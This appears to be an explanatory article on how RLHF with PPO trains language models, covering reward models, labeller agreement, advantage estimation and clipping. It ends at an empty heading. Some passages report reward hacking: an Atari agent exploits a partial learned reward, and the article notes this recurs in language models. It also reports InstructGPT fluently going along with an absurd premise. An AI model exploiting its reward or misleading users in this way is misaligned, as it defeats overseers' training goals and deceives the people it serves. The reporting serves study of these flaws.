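# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how PPO was used on language models, and what is known of its effect on output quality

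## From text prediction to training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write down a formula for it. People compare the system's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any output. The system is then trained to produce outputs that score higher. From 2019 OpenAI, and later other developers, used RLHF on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They did this last stage of training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The developers reported that the trained models wrote text that was easier to follow and better suited to the request, and that raters chose it more often than text from models without this training. Newer methods, such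 as direct preference optimisation, have since replaced PPO in much of this training. It is harder to determine how much of the reported improvement came from PPO itself.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary is the fixed list of every token the model can produce. It usually holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8 per cent, "women" 6 per cent and "students" 3 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text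 and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the program picks a token that marks the end, or when the text reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of everything before it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start from this rule, which for a text of T tokens reads

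$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where P is the probability that the model assigns and w with the subscript t is the token at position t. The formula matters because it makes a language model look like something reinforcement learning already knew how to train. In that field a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Take the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, and a language model is a policy without any alteration.

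Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. At each position in the text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this training reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality or later use.

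A model trained only to predict text may continue an instruction instead of following it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, shows how the base model GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolboy whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. This is a reasonable prediction, because a request for a story on a web page may well be part of a list of writing exercises, where another exercise would come next. Given the same request, InstructGPT began a story about a lost and exhausted frog.

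Ouyang and colleagues picked that prompt to show the contrast, but they did not pick among the outputs. A base model does not always fail in this way. When they asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it answered about half the time, though the sample they printed contains only four multiple-choice options and no answer. A much larger base model can also continue past the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, a convention on plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, replied in two sentences.

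The meaning of "base model" has become less clear since 2022. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned ordinary documents into billions of synthetic pairs of instructions and answers, enough to train a model from scratch on nothing else. A model trained this way skips the stage of plain text prediction that preceded PPO in all the older studies.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and PPO

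The simplest remedy is to show the model what answers look like. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write or choose example answers, and the developer trains the base model further on them. The objective is still to predict the next token, but it is now computed over the tokens of the answer, given the prompt. InstructGPT's SFT training set had about 12,700 prompts, nearly nine in ten of them written by hired labellers.

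*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI study, describes the weaknesses of training a model to imitate human text. Next-token training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also trains the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data along with the good ones. Developers want high-quality answers, but an answer's likelihood under human text is only loosely related to its quality.

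RLHF adds a judgement of whole answers, which Ouyang and colleagues applied in three stages. First, labellers write demonstrations, and the developer fine-tunes the base model on them. Second, labellers rank four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model that gives higher scores to the answers people would prefer. Third, the fine-tuned model answers a further 31,000 prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores each answer, and PPO adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned model it started from by reducing the reward as their probabilities diverge. The developer can then collect comparisons of the new model's outputs and repeat the last two stages.

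Lambert calls this the canonical recipe and distinguishes its parts by what the model learns from each. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one particular answer and moves it towards that answer token by token. The preference stages use judgements of complete answers, including answers to avoid, which a set of good examples cannot show.

### From simulated robots to language

The method comes from work that did not involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but may not be able to demonstrate. For example, people can't easily show a robot with a nonhuman body how to move. Asking people to score everything the system does would also take far too much of their time, since such training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

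The researchers used a model of a person's preferences to do most of the scoring. The system played an Atari game or controlled a simulated robot. A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and ordinary reinforcement learning trained the system to raise the predicted reward while the person continued to compare new clips. The person gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which the researchers had no reward function available.

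Results were more mixed on tasks with a known score. In the robot simulations, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. In the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced substantial learning in most cases but often fell short of training on the true reward, and in Qbert the system never got past the first level. In a further experiment, the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start. The learned reward then captured only part of the goal, and the system exploited that partial reward, a problem that later recurred with language models. In the tennis-like game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

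The idea of learning from human ratings was older, and Christiano and colleagues cite earlier examples, including work by Akrour and by Wilson in 2012 and a system called TAMER. Their contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. They trained the Atari systems with advantage actor-critic and the robots with trust region policy optimisation, not with PPO.

Ziegler and colleagues brought PPO into this work in 2019, when they applied the method to text using GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on human ratings the same year, and Jaques and colleagues had already applied reinforcement learning to human preferences in dialogue. OpenAI's tasks were narrow at first. Ziegler and colleagues had the model continue passages of fiction in a given style and summarise articles and posts, and Stiennon and colleagues then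 concentrated on summaries. InstructGPT was the first of these OpenAI projects to apply the method to whatever customers asked for.

The model that reinforcement learning started from also changed. In 2019 it was the pretrained language model, except in the style tasks, where the model first had supervised training on books. In 2020 and 2022 it was a model already trained on human-written examples of the task. Before-and-after comparisons in these studies therefore have different baselines.

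### Coherence and contextual appropriateness

"Better text" covers at least two qualities, and the studies did not measure them in the same way or even in the same places.

Stiennon and colleagues defined coherence as how easy a summary was to understand when read on its own, and asked labellers to rate it from 1 to 7. A 1 meant the summary was impossible to understand, a 4 meant it had mistakes or confusing phrasing that made it a bit hard to follow, and a 7 meant it was perfectly clear. The researchers told labellers to care more about whether they could understand the summary than about its grammar. Labellers rated accuracy, coverage of the important points and overall quality on separate scales, so a clear but false summary could get the highest score for coherence and the lowest for accuracy.

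Contextual appropriateness, which has no such scale, here stands for a group of yes-or-no labels that Ouyang and colleagues collected on InstructGPT's outputs. The labels recorded whether an output failed to follow the correct instruction, whether it satisfied a constraint stated in the request, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. An output can do well on one label and badly on another, for example by keeping to two paragraphs but addressing the wrong question. The labellers also had to guess at intent, because they had not written the prompts and could not see what the customers meant to do with the answers. For borderline cases, the instructions told labellers to ask themselves which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant".

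The samples above show that a response can have one of the two qualities without the other. GPT-3's three extra story requests are clear French sentences, coherent but useless to someone who wanted a story. Llama's reply about the president contains the right name but then stops making sense. InstructGPT could also produce coherent text that wasn't useful. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote a fluent paragraph about what "some experts" believe, without pointing out that the premise was absurd.

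The 2022 list of labels has no entry for coherence. The labellers' instructions list clear language as one of several examples of being helpful, but labellers could record it only in the overall rating. The reward in the 2019 style tasks didn't measure coherence either. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge style, and relied on the KL penalty to preserve the coherence the language model already had and keep the text on topic. Evidence that PPO made text more coherent in the rubric's sense therefore has to come mainly from summaries, while evidence on appropriateness comes mainly from general assistants. The most common measure, the win rate (the share of paired comparisons in which people prefer one model's output), mixes both with everything else a rater likes.

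### What beat what

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations comes before PPO, so comparing the RLHF model with the base model doesn't isolate the effect of PPO. Even when the RLHF model is much better, most of the improvement can come from the demonstrations.

Labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study liked GPT-3's outputs least. GPT-3 did better when a few worked examples were placed before the request, which requires no training; two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prefix. Supervised fine-tuning did better again, and PPO did best. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and to GPT-3 with the worked examples 71 per cent of the time, so some of its advantage in the first comparison came from GPT-3 being poorly prompted. Neither figure isolates the effect of PPO, because InstructGPT had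 also been through supervised fine-tuning. Isolating it requires comparing the supervised model with the PPO model.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, led with the finding that labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result reflects the combined effect of all the training stages. The announcement also suggests that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data used in pretraining. If so, it is more important to know which stage unlocked them. Lambert recalls that in 2023 many companies doubted they needed RLHF, under the slogan that instruction tuning was enough, and argues that the evidence has since gone against them.

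Even a fair comparison between the supervised model and the PPO model doesn't show how much of any gain is due to PPO itself. The PPO model has also benefited from tens of thousands of human rankings that the supervised model never trained on. The gain could come from this extra data, and another algorithm might have used it equally well.

Developers' own studies can show whether the people they hired preferred the new outputs on the prompts they chose. Some of these studies are easier for outsiders to check than others. Stiennon and colleagues released more than 64,000 of their comparisons, whereas OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to the InstructGPT announcement that customers were using models trained by a slightly different method from the published one. Independent reproductions test whether the result holds with a different team, model and data. To find out which ingredient causes a gain,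 researchers need controlled experiments that change one thing, such as the algorithm or the source of the comparisons, and hold the others fixed. They can use theory to work out what the training objective favours when optimisation succeeds completely, and what to expect when the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Deployed models can show habits that no laboratory test was designed to find, but they have usually been through so many kinds of training that it is difficult to trace a habit to PPO.

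## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

The reward model stands in for people during PPO training, so any error in its predictions of what they prefer becomes an error in the training target.

### Collecting the comparisons

Developers ask people to compare outputs rather than score them because people find it hard to score consistently. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in early experiments that asked for absolute scores, and their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. They had a labeller pick the best of four outputs for each prompt, so that reading the prompt once yielded more than one comparison. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs of summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised model it started from and the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

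For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected comparisons during conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

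Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by having people rank four to nine answers per prompt. Each answer in a ranking forms a pair with every other, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36.

### Turning choices into a score

The last layer of a language model turns its internal representation of a text into one number for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). To make a reward model, OpenAI's researchers took a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and replaced this layer with one that gives a single number. The new layer starts with random weights, while the rest of the network keeps its trained weights. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation project with open models and took the number only at the token that marks the end of the answer. Training does not use the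 numbers at earlier tokens, which are almost always negative and have no meaning as scores.

The training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

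where r is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent and a lead of two means 88 per cent.

For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The subscript w marks the answer the person preferred, and l marks the other. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

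In InstructGPT's data, pairs taken from the same ranking overlap. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the same answer could be used in eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the answers in the training set at the expense of new ones. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same update and divided the loss by the number of pairs. This saved computing, because the model had to process each answer only once, and the model predicted held-out choices much better.

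Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary until the developer sets it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. A positive score then means that an answer scored above the average demonstration, but it may still score below the demonstration for the same prompt, since demonstrations' scores vary too.

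### A worked example

Huang and colleagues published scores for several summaries of one Reddit post, in which a 22-year-old describes falling for a friend after five years with a girlfriend. A summary from a PPO model scored 2.87. One from a model trained with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, scored 1.35. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

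$$\sigma(2.87 - 1.35) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.52}} \approx 0.82$$

The reward model therefore predicts an 82 per cent chance that a labeller would prefer the PPO summary. However, the model matched the labeller's choice in only about 69 per cent of validation pairs, and Huang and colleagues found that the gaps between its scores did not match its accuracy well. The printed DPO summary also lacks the end marker, and a score is valid only at that marker. In addition, the PPO model had been trained to raise scores of this kind. The Reddit user's own summary scored −1.66, so the same formula gives the PPO summary a 99 per cent chance of being preferred to it.

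### How noisy the comparisons are

People often disagree about which answer is better, even when they know the instructions well. The developers measured this in several ways.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019, positive style | Researchers with labellers | Best of four | 38% |
| OpenAI, 2019, summaries | Researchers with labellers | Best of four | 46% |
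| OpenAI, 2019, both tasks | Researchers with each other | Best of four | About 60% |
| OpenAI, 2020, summaries | Labellers with researchers | Better of two | 77% |
| OpenAI, 2020, summaries | Researchers with each other | Better of two | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labellers with each other | Ranked answers | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Held-out labellers with each other | Ranked answers | 77.3% |
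| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | Better of two | About 63% |

The rise in agreement between labellers and researchers from 2019 to 2020 looks larger than it was. Labellers chose from four options in 2019 and two in 2020, so the agreement expected from random guessing rose from 25 to 50 per cent. A fairer comparison is with how often the researchers agreed with each other. The labellers fell well short of that rate in 2019 but matched it in 2020. By then, OpenAI had started to train labellers in detail, answer their questions in a shared chat room and monitor how often they agreed with the researchers.

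Anthropic selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Bai and colleagues called the resulting agreement poor, though they suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons used to measure it were unrepresentative.

Noise in the human comparisons carries over into the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of choices by the others. The small gap suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared. But all the labellers had passed the same screening test, so the result may not hold for the wider public.

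A reward model that always picked the more popular answer would agree with individual labellers more often than the 72.6 per cent of the time that they agreed with each other. If a fraction p of labellers favour the more popular answer in every pair, two labellers chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. The highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting an individual labeller's choices would then be about 84 per cent. If some pairs are more contested than others, this limit is lower, but it can't fall below 72.6 per cent. InstructGPT's reward models were therefore at most about 11 points short of the best possible result.

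A reward model that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence is accurate. Bai and colleagues checked that confidence by comparing the gap between two answers' scores with how often people chose the higher-scoring answer. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the Bradley–Terry prediction very well, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. However, accuracy fell when both answers already had high scores, and PPO pushes the policy towards such answers.

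Some of the errors were also large. In Anthropic's worst case, someone asked how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search, while the other gave a polished explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward model strongly favoured the polished one. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply, so it was unlike the machine-written text in the training data.

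### What a single score loses

Random mistakes largely cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but lasting differences in taste do not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators preferred different answers in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. When the researchers read samples of these disputed pairs, they found that differences over how long the answer should be played a part in about four in ten, while errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 per cent. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers, both of reasonable length, ran to 356 and 53 words.

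Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the long answer. Developers commonly train on only the majority's choice, which discards the other 40 people's choices. If they train on every individual choice instead, the loss is lowest when the long answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the other answer. But the same gap would result if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and chose almost at random. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that a scalar model represents disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the scores.

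In practice, the gap between two answers' scores may not shrink enough when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on majority labels from one of the datasets. On pairs where the annotators had agreed, the models predicted an average 79 per cent chance that the higher-scoring answer would be preferred. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 66 per cent. When annotators were split over which answer was better, the score gaps were similar to those on agreed pairs, even for models trained on every individual label. PPO with such a reward model rewards the policy for satisfying one group of annotators as if all of them agreed.

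Single scores also can't represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, then A also scores above C.

Researchers have proposed reward models that predict a spread of scores rather than a single score. The version by Zhang and colleagues was better than standard models at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings often fall into separate clusters, which an average would hide. However, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows that when a single score per answer does describe people's preferences, every comparison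 involving an answer helps to estimate its score. A model that doesn't assume this has to learn each pair separately and needs more labels.

Some labels may not record a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators will choose a response even when they have no view or their view depends on how the question is worded, and that developers cannot yet distinguish these choices from those that reflect a firm view.

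### How accurate reward models are now

Recent benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model can find the correct answer, not whether it agrees with people, so their results don't continue the series from 2022. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model usually has to score one good answer above three bad ones, which guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time. The best of the more than 100 models tested averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 98 per cent at spotting off-topic answers but 66 per cent at checking precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter u. Many other leading models scored below 50 per cent on these instructions. This weakness matters for contextual appropriateness, because a reward model that misses broken constraints can't train a policy to follow them.

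A reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good result from PPO. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that benchmark scores separated the poor ones from the decent ones, but the decent ones all gave similar results. The policy did markedly worse when it and its reward model came from different branches of training, even if both started from the same base model.

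Many newer reward models write out an evaluation before they choose. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, trained one to list the differences between two answers, decide which of them matter and judge the answers on those. It averaged 81.1 per cent over two benchmarks, against 79.1 for the best single-score model in their comparison and 79.6 for the 2024 model GPT-4o used as a judge. Its lead over the single-score model came entirely from RM-Bench, which tests whether style can mislead a reward model. On the other benchmark, the single-score model led by 90.4 to 86.1.

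A model's written evaluation is not always the real basis for a good choice. With only two options, the model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' evaluations with critiques written by people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was flawed 34 per cent of the time.

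### Replacing human labels

The comparisons no longer have to come from people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2 choose between the two answers in each pair. They asked the model to reason about the pair, then read off the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2". Because the model tended to favour one position, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, and used each to train a policy with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO.

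Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with AI labels to those from the supervised model 71 per cent of the time. For the model trained with human labels, the figure was 73 per cent. When evaluators compared summaries from these two models directly, they favoured neither overall. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining both kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone.

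Another substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A person or a model writes the rubric, and a model judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, checks each answer against it. *Rubricon* (2026) describes training a model on health questions with rewards based on automatically written rubrics. The model scored higher on expert-written rubrics than one trained with rubrics from a rival generator, although the same model judge graded the answers in both training and testing.

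In *JudgmentBench* (May 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Their results favoured preferences. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to judge it both by rubric and by pairwise comparison. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for pairwise choices and 0.15 for rubric scores, and the choices took less than half the time. The same pattern held when language models were the judges. The study covers only 30 tasks and one set of rubrics, but it suggests that a list of criteria can miss much of what an expert recognises in a direct comparison.

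These experiments show that models can do much of the labelling, but they do not show how much of it models do for commercial systems. Existing preference labels are also still used to check machine-written ones. For example, to prepare their training data, Chen and colleagues had a large language model write evaluations of about 109,000 pairs from existing datasets, and kept only the evaluations whose verdict matched the original label.

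## How PPO trains a language model against the reward model

The reward model gives one score for a whole answer, but a language model writes the answer one token at a time, and training can only change token probabilities. PPO turns the score into a separate adjustment for each token. It also limits the size of those adjustments, because a model that changes too much at once can stop producing usable text.

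### The models and the prompts

This stage usually needs four models in memory:

- The policy, which writes the answers.
- The reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was before PPO began.
- The reward model, also frozen, which scores finished answers.
- The value model, which reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward still to come.

Training changes only the policy and the value model. It usually involves three or four models in total, according to Huang and colleagues. OpenAI's 2019 code needed only three, because an extra layer on the policy produced the value prediction. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks for the policy and the value model, because updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained policy early in training.

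The policy, reward model and value model don't have to be the same size. Stiennon and colleagues used one size for all three, but Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a value model of 6 billion parameters each with every policy, including the one with 175 billion. Larger reward models trained less stably and would have made PPO require much more compute.

Each step starts with a batch of prompts, often 512. The prompts need no human answers or labels, so developers can use more of them than in supervised training. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries of a suitable length, but for PPO they could use 287,790 posts with summaries of any length. Developers can also reuse prompts, and the policy writes a new answer each time. InstructGPT's policy wrote 256,000 answers in training, about eight for each prompt.

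### The penalised reward

The policy samples an answer, and the reward model scores it at the token that marks its end. The program then subtracts the KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π with the subscript "ref" is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each token. The program can therefore charge each token for its own change in probability and add the score at the last token, T:

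$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.15 and the policy gives it 0.30, then with β at 0.05 the penalty subtracts 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035 points, from the reward. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 gives the same penalty, because only the ratio matters. A token that has become half as likely adds 0.035 points to the reward when the policy picks it. But the policy picks such tokens less often, so the penalty can't average below zero over many answers. The penalty is exactly zero in the first step, because the policy and the reference model are still identical.

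The penalties on individual tokens add up to about 1.4 points in a 40-token summary where every token has doubled in probability. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.4 points means an 80 per cent chance of being preferred. The change therefore increases the net reward only if the reward model predicts that the new summary would be preferred to the old one more than 80 per cent of the time.

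### From one score to an advantage for each token

The reward model's score for a response doesn't show how much each token contributed. PPO estimates this with a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) developed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* and tested on simulated robots that learned to walk and stand up.

PPO uses a quantity called the advantage, A = Q − V. V is the total reward the policy can expect from a given point in the answer onwards, averaged over all the ways it might continue. Q is the same expectation once the policy has chosen a particular next token. The advantage therefore measures how much better or worse that token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Training should make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

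No one knows V exactly, so the value model estimates it. It learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that actually followed. The program then measures how far each token changed the outlook:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where s with the subscript t is the prompt plus all the tokens before token t. Generalised advantage estimation adds up these changes from the current token to the end of the answer, giving less weight to later ones:

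$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount γ reduces the value of later rewards. OpenAI's language projects set it to 1, so that the score at the end of the answer counts in full even for the first token. The other parameter, λ, controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. When λ is 0, a token's advantage is any immediate reward plus the change in the value model's prediction after that token. This estimate has little noise but is wrong wherever the value model is wrong. When λ is 1, the advantage is the reward that actually followed minus the value model's prediction. This is right on average even if the value model is poor, but it is noisy because it depends on the random choice of every later token. Schulman and colleagues considered systematic error worse than noise, because more data can average out only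 the noise. The usual setting for language models is 0.95, close to the noisy end.

Suppose the policy summarises a Reddit post about a first date as "Need beach tips", followed by the end marker, and each word is one token. The reward model gives the summary 1.5 points. Only "beach" has become more likely since training began, with its probability rising from 0.15 to 0.30.

| Token | Reward | Value model's prediction before the token | Change in outlook (δ) | Advantage (λ = 0.95) |
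|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.614 |
| beach | −0.035 | 0.900 | 0.365 | 0.541 |
| tips | 0 | 1.300 | −0.100 | 0.185 |
| End marker | 1.500 | 1.200 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The calculation starts at the end marker and works backwards. The value model predicted 1.2 points just before the end marker and the summary received 1.5, so the end marker's advantage is 0.3. The advantage of "tips" is its own change of −0.1 plus 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.185.

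The value model's prediction fell after "tips", so with λ at 0 training would make that word less likely. With λ at 0.95, the better-than-expected score outweighs the fall, and the word becomes more likely. A single answer isn't enough to tell which change is correct, so training depends on the errors averaging out over hundreds of thousands of answers.

OpenAI's code then whitens the advantages, which means it subtracts the average advantage from each one and divides by the standard deviation. An advantage of +2 is then two standard deviations above the group's average, so a token in a good answer can end up with a negative advantage if other answers were better.

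### The clipped update

The simplest method is to take one training step using the advantages and then discard the answers. But writing and scoring new answers is slow, so learning from each batch several times is more efficient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO for this purpose in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They note that with the simple method, repeated steps on the same data often change the policy so much that they ruin it.

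PPO keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved since the policy wrote the answer:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and "old" marks the policy that wrote the batch. The ratio starts at 1. PPO then maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

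The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε at 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

If a token's probability has risen by 30 per cent, its ratio is 1.3. With an advantage of +2, the first term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller term, 2.4. Because this value stays the same however much further the ratio rises, the token stops contributing to the update.

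If the advantage is −2, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4, and the smaller is now the unclipped −2.6. This term improves as the ratio falls, so the update continues to lower the probability of a worse-than-average token that the policy had made more likely. At a ratio of 0.7, the update stops for an advantage of −2 and continues for +2. Clipping therefore stops the update only when the ratio has already moved too far in the direction that improves the objective.

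Schulman and colleagues compared the alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Training without a limit averaged −0.39, because on one task the policy became far worse than an untrained one. These results help explain why the limit exists, but they come from small networks controlling robots and don't establish how much it matters for language models.

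Clipping may take effect less often in language-model training than its prominence suggests. When a whole batch goes into a single update, clipping has no effect on the first pass because every ratio is still 1. InstructGPT's training split each batch into eight parts and used each part once, so clipping could affect only the parts after the first. In a 2023 study of OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues found that clipping took effect about 0.5 per cent of the time early in training.

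Ratios can also exceed the limits despite clipping. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as removing the incentive to move a ratio outside the range. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for some tokens can push the ratios of others past 1.2. In one run that Huang and colleagues recorded, the largest ratio was 1.81 and the smallest was 0.40.

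### What the KL penalty does

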